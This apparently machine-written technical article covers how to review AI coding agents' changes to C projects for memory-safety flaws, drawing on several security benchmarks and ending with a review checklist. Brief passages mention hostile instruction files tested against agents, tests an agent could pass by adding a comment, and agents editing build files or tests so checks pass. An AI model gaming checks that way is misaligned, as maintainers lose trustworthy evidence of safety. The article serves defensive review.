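Keeping some inputs out of the loop for a single final test also helps. For the name reader, the loop might use a capacity of 16 while the final test uses 1, 8 and 32. The `n == 16` repair would pass every round and then fail the final test. Once the script returns that failure to the model, the input that caused it is part of the loop, and the next final test needs new inputs.

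## Accepting model-written changes to an existing C project

A maintainer of a large C project usually receives a model's work as a finished change to a few files that builds and passes the project's tests. In benchmarks that imitate this situation, roughly a third to a half of working changes still fail a security test, so passing the project's tests is a weak reason to merge a change.

### What the changed lines leave out

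Reviewers normally read a diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. In an existing project, the code that makes a line safe or unsafe may be in a file that the agent never touched. Suppose somebody asks an agent to support longer names:

```c
/* config.h, edited by the agent */
#define NAME_CAP 32                    /* was 16 */

/* login.c, not in the diff */
char name[16];
if (read_name(name, NAME_CAP, packet, len) != 0) return -1;
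```

Before the change, `login.c` passed a capacity of 16 for a 16-byte array, which was correct only by luck. Now a 20-letter name writes 21 bytes, five of them outside the array. The diff contains one harmless-looking line, and tests with short names still pass under ASan.

Large projects also tend to have their own allocators. A pool allocator gets one big block from `malloc` and hands out pieces of it.

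```c
char *name = pool_alloc(pool, n);      /* no room for the zero */
memcpy(name, packet + 1, n);
name[n] = '\0';
```

If `n` is 16, the terminating zero can land in the next piece, which may belong to another part of the program. ASan treats the whole block as one object, so it reports nothing. ASan provides macros that an allocator can use to mark gaps between pieces as unusable, but it is simpler to use a test build in which `pool_alloc` calls `malloc` for every request.

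An agent has to learn a project's conventions by reading similar code in the project. This helps its changes fit in, but if the similar code lacks a length check, the new code may lack it too.

### Filling a gap: SecRepoBench

*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) contains 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. Each task starts from a vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz found and that developers fixed by editing one function. The researchers removed the code that the fix had touched. If the fix only added a check, they also removed some neighboring code so that the gap would not suggest the answer. The agent receives the whole project and a description of the missing code, with no mention of security.

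The new code has to pass the project's own unit tests, at least one of which runs the function in question. The researchers then run the proof-of-concept input that crashed the original faulty code and count any crash as a vulnerability.

| Setup | Passed the unit tests | Passed and did not crash | Share of working code that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o3 | 76.4% | 53.5% | 30% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 36% |
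| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | 50.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 39.3% | 27% |

GPT-5 alone received only the five functions that a search ranked most relevant, while the open-source agent OpenHands let it explore the project. Exploring the project raised GPT-5's rate of working code by 25.5 percentage points, but it raised the share of code that survived the crashing input by only 4.7 points. Passing the functional tests was therefore slightly weaker evidence of safety for the agent's code than for code from GPT-5 alone.

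With o3, the best setup, 27 of 318 answers did not compile, mostly because the agent had invented a plausible variable, field or macro. Answers that worked but crashed most often lacked a check. In Hunspell, a spelling checker, for example, the agent did not compare an index with the word's length. Other answers contained a wrong check, called the wrong allocation function or miscalculated a buffer's size. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date, though the mistakes are familiar.

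### Where people made the mistake: SecureVibeBench

SecRepoBench shows the agent exactly where to write. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead returns each project to its state just before a person introduced a vulnerability and gives the agent that person's task.

To find the commit that introduced each vulnerability, the researchers traced the lines changed by its fix back to the commit that wrote them. They then ran the crashing input on the fix, the suspected commit and the version before it, and kept the case only if the suspected commit was the only one of the three that was vulnerable. Of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 254 passed this test and 105 passed the later quality checks. The tasks come from 41 projects that average about 555,000 lines. The original human-written changes averaged 42.5 lines in two files.

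An agent's change counts as correct if it gives the same results as the person's change on the project's tests. It counts as secure if the known input doesn't trigger the old vulnerability and the static analyzer Semgrep reports nothing new. The best setup, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code for 46.7 percent of tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8 percent, so about half of its working changes failed the security checks. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

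The researchers chose only tasks in which a person had made the mistake, so the human score is zero by construction. The result therefore doesn't show that agents write worse code than people.

Some of the verdicts are debatable too. Chen and colleagues checked 120 pieces of code that Semgrep had flagged and found about half of them harmless. In one task, from the photo library rawspeed, the instructions were to enforce a lower limit on a computed value and check the upper limit with an `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so, and the benchmark counted its code as vulnerable because an input could trigger the `assert`, though a maintainer who wrote those instructions would be partly responsible. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 limited the value at both ends and passed.

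### C results in the Last Secure Code Benchmark

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* adds models from 2026 and reports C separately. Its 23 C vulnerabilities each yield three tasks, from a single function to a large part of a project. Across six models, 30.0 percent of the C attempts passed both the functional and the security tests. Wu and colleagues list these rates by model, without any security reminder in the prompt:

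| Model | C tasks | Memory-safety tasks, all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 36% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | 26% | 29% |

Each model attempted 69 C tasks, so the three-point gap between Qwen3.8-Max and the next two models is about two tasks. Seventeen of the 23 C vulnerabilities are memory errors, and the others include a path traversal and a missing login check. On the memory-safety tasks, 77.5 percent of attempts worked and 34.3 percent were also secure, so more than half of the working code failed a security test.

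These rates are lower than SecRepoBench's despite the newer models, but the tasks are harder. Wu and colleagues selected difficult vulnerabilities in large projects, asked for much more code, and ran an average of 6.8 security tests per task instead of one. They also rewrote the inherited tests, because some only searched the source for particular words, so an agent could pass them by adding a comment.

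Security experts also read 20 failed attempts by each model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's public code from memory, including the vulnerability. One C++ task, from the image library libheif, required a function that follows an image's references to other images in the same file. Five models handled an empty list of references. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the first entry without checking that there was one, as the original vulnerable code did, and the program crashed on every malformed file.

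There are no comparable figures for agents that write C code, receive test failures and try again. Le and colleagues used FALCON in agents that edit whole projects, but only on Python tasks.

### Copying the neighbors

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents copy unsafe code. The experiment changes the neighboring code and keeps the task the same.

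The researchers began with CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, each with the faulty code, the official fix and an input that triggers the crash. In 804 of these, the fix changed a single function, and for 253 of those, an automatic search found similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers read about 50 of the 253 and kept 20, from FFmpeg, Ghostscript, libxml2, OpenSC and c-blosc2. They removed the code around each vulnerability and wrote a short description of what the removed code should do, with no security requirement.

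Each task then got two versions of its project, one where the similar code elsewhere is safe and one where it is unsafe. One version is the original project, and the researchers made the other by editing the neighboring code. They checked that the old faulty code crashed in both versions and that the official fix crashed in neither, so the edits had not changed the vulnerability itself.

Five agents attempted each version of every task five times. An attempt succeeded if the project built and the known input no longer triggered the vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 percent of attempts with safe neighbors and 42 percent with unsafe ones. Unsafe neighbors lowered the success rates of all five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by 25 to 49 percentage points, averaging 35.4.

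A task from OpenSC, a library for smart cards, shows how the copying works. The missing code had to append a two-byte file number to a path stored in a fixed array. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same operation in the driver for another card. With safe neighbors, that driver contained a check, and the agent copied it. In simplified form, the code does this:

```c
if (path->len >= MAX_PATH - 2)           /* only in the safe version */
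    return -1;
path->value[path->len++] = id >> 8;      /* high byte */
path->value[path->len++] = id & 0xFF;    /* low byte */
```

When the neighboring code was unsafe, the agent copied the same block without the `if`. It then looked for a way to compile its work, found no configured Makefile and skipped that step. The project did build, and the known input crashed it.

The experiment is good evidence that neighboring code caused the difference in results, because nothing else varied. But there was no neutral version of each project, so the experiment can't separate the harm from unsafe code from the benefit of safe code. The 20 tasks come from places where similar code exists, and the effect should be smaller elsewhere. The success rates are generous because the researchers ran no functional tests, so code that did nothing useful could count as a success if it compiled.

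Wording in the prompt changed the size of the gap but did not remove it:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Gap between safe and unsafe neighbors |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or a general request for secure code | 11 to 32 points |

With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the neighboring code was safe and in 68 percent of attempts when it was unsafe. Asking the model to follow house style made unsafe neighboring code more harmful in this experiment, although such a request seems reasonable and probably appears in many instruction files. The hostile instruction files that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested on SecRepoBench tasks had much less effect, but the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

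Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the specific bug in 69.9 percent of cases on average. The test included only vulnerable code, so it did not measure how often the agents would raise false alarms. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5 percent of cases. Without a prompt to review, agents seldom mentioned the bug. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8 percent of its vulnerable answers and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 never did.

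The effect was much weaker in a second experiment, in which agents wrote 96 web applications in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust. Compared with having no neighbors, insecure applications in neighboring folders lowered the share of working, secure answers by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Neighbors whose flaws could not occur in the new application made little difference. The effect was probably larger in C and C++ because agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task, whereas the web applications were independent of each other.

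### What one crashing input can establish

SecRepoBench, SecureVibeBench and Sun's experiment all rely on an input found by attacking the old code. The maintainer has a reproducible fault to investigate if the new code crashes on that input, but learns much less if it doesn't.

Suppose the name reader's known crashing input is the 4-byte packet that begins with 200, and an agent rewrites the function with this check:

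```c
if (len == 0 || packet[0] > len - 1) return -1;   /* no test against cap */
```

The function now rejects the known packet and would pass as secure in a benchmark. But a well-formed 201-byte packet with a 200-letter name passes the check, and the function writes 185 bytes past the end of the 16-byte buffer. The known packet only tested for the read past the end of the packet, so testing for this write requires a separate input.

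An input can also fail to reach the new code, for example because the rewritten parser rejects an earlier field. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the gap at the vulnerable line where they could. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an old input also works as a test of new code.

That assumption often fails for repairs. *P2Patch* covers 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, and in 41 percent of runs its attacking model found a way around a patch that had already passed validation. New implementations differ more from the old code than patches do, so there is no reason to expect a single input to be more informative for them. The absolute success rates above are therefore probably too high. The gap Sun measured is more reliable because Sun tested both versions with the same input.

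*SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, notes that replaying an exploit can't show whether a patch has changed the program's other behavior. Some of the repair tools it covers therefore run the original and patched programs on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

### An acceptance check for a bounds-relevant change

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort, and each one relies on the earlier ones having passed. A change is bounds-relevant if it adds or alters a pointer, a buffer, a length or a limit, including a limit in a header.

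The maintainer starts by finding each new or changed pointer and its length.

```sh
git diff -W main...HEAD -- '*.c' '*.h'   # shows whole functions
git grep -nw NAME_CAP                    # every use of a changed limit
```

For each pointer, somebody should write down the line that allocates the memory, the expression that gives its length, and the line that checks that length against the allocated size. An agent can draft this list. For example, searching for `NAME_CAP` leads to `login.c`, where a reader finds the 16-byte array. If a pointer has no length, or its length comes from the message it is supposed to limit, the code goes back to the agent before anybody runs a test.

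The maintainer should next check that the change follows the project's interface rules. If the project bans raw pointers or calls such as `memcpy` outside a buffer module, the maintainer should run its checking script on the new code. The maintainer should also look for new exemptions and for edits to build files, tests or fuzz harnesses, because each of these can make a later check pass without making the code safer.

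The maintainer builds the project with warnings and sanitizers enabled and runs the full test suite. `-Wconversion` catches a 64-bit length stored in a 32-bit variable. The build also catches invented names and compile errors in changes the agent never built. A sanitizer build should replace pool allocators with `malloc`, or the sanitizer will miss most overruns from one piece of the pool into another.

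The next step is to fuzz the functions through which outside data reaches the new code. A project in OSS-Fuzz already has harnesses for some of them. The starting inputs should include every saved crashing input and lengths on either side of each new limit, here names of 15, 16, 31 and 32 letters. A coverage report should confirm that the fuzzer ran the new code. The harness can also compare the old and new versions' results for behavior that the change should not affect.

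The last automated step is to look for the same flaw nearby. For the OpenSC code, one search finds other places that append to a path:

```sh
git grep -nE 'value\[.*len\+\+\]' -- '*.c'
```

Finding and fixing similar unsafe code in the project is worthwhile even if the new code is correct. Sun and colleagues' automatic search found similar code for almost a third of the single-function vulnerabilities, though a human reader would probably reject some of those matches. Each fix removes an existing bug and an example that the next agent would otherwise copy, so it is better to do this before asking an agent for new code.

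| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A new function takes a pointer without a capacity | list of pointers; interface rules |
| An old caller's 16-byte array no longer matches `NAME_CAP` | search for the changed limit |
| A length loses its high bits | compiler warnings |
| `n > cap` where the code needs `n >= cap` | fuzzing, or a 16-letter test under ASan |
| A pool allocation leaves no room for the zero | fuzzing, if the test build replaces the pool with `malloc` |
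| The agent copied code that lacked a check | fuzzing for the copy; nearby search for the original |
| A span has the array's size instead of the number of bytes received | a human reader |

A tool can confirm that every access respects a stated length, but somebody who knows the project has to confirm that the length is correct. Reading the change is also the best way to notice additions that nobody requested. One SecureVibeBench task required only that output go in a temporary directory, but the agent added a call to `system` that created the directory with a shell command. That call could let an attacker who controlled the path run commands.

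When a change is meant to fix a bug, the reviewer has to decide whether the new check addresses the cause or only stops the reported crash. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, expert review usually gets this right but takes too much labor to keep up with modern backlogs. Small changes are easier to review because there are fewer pointers to trace. Asking the agent to review its own change also takes almost no effort, and Sun's results suggest that it will often identify the bug. If it reports no bug, someone still has to read the file where the memory is allocated.
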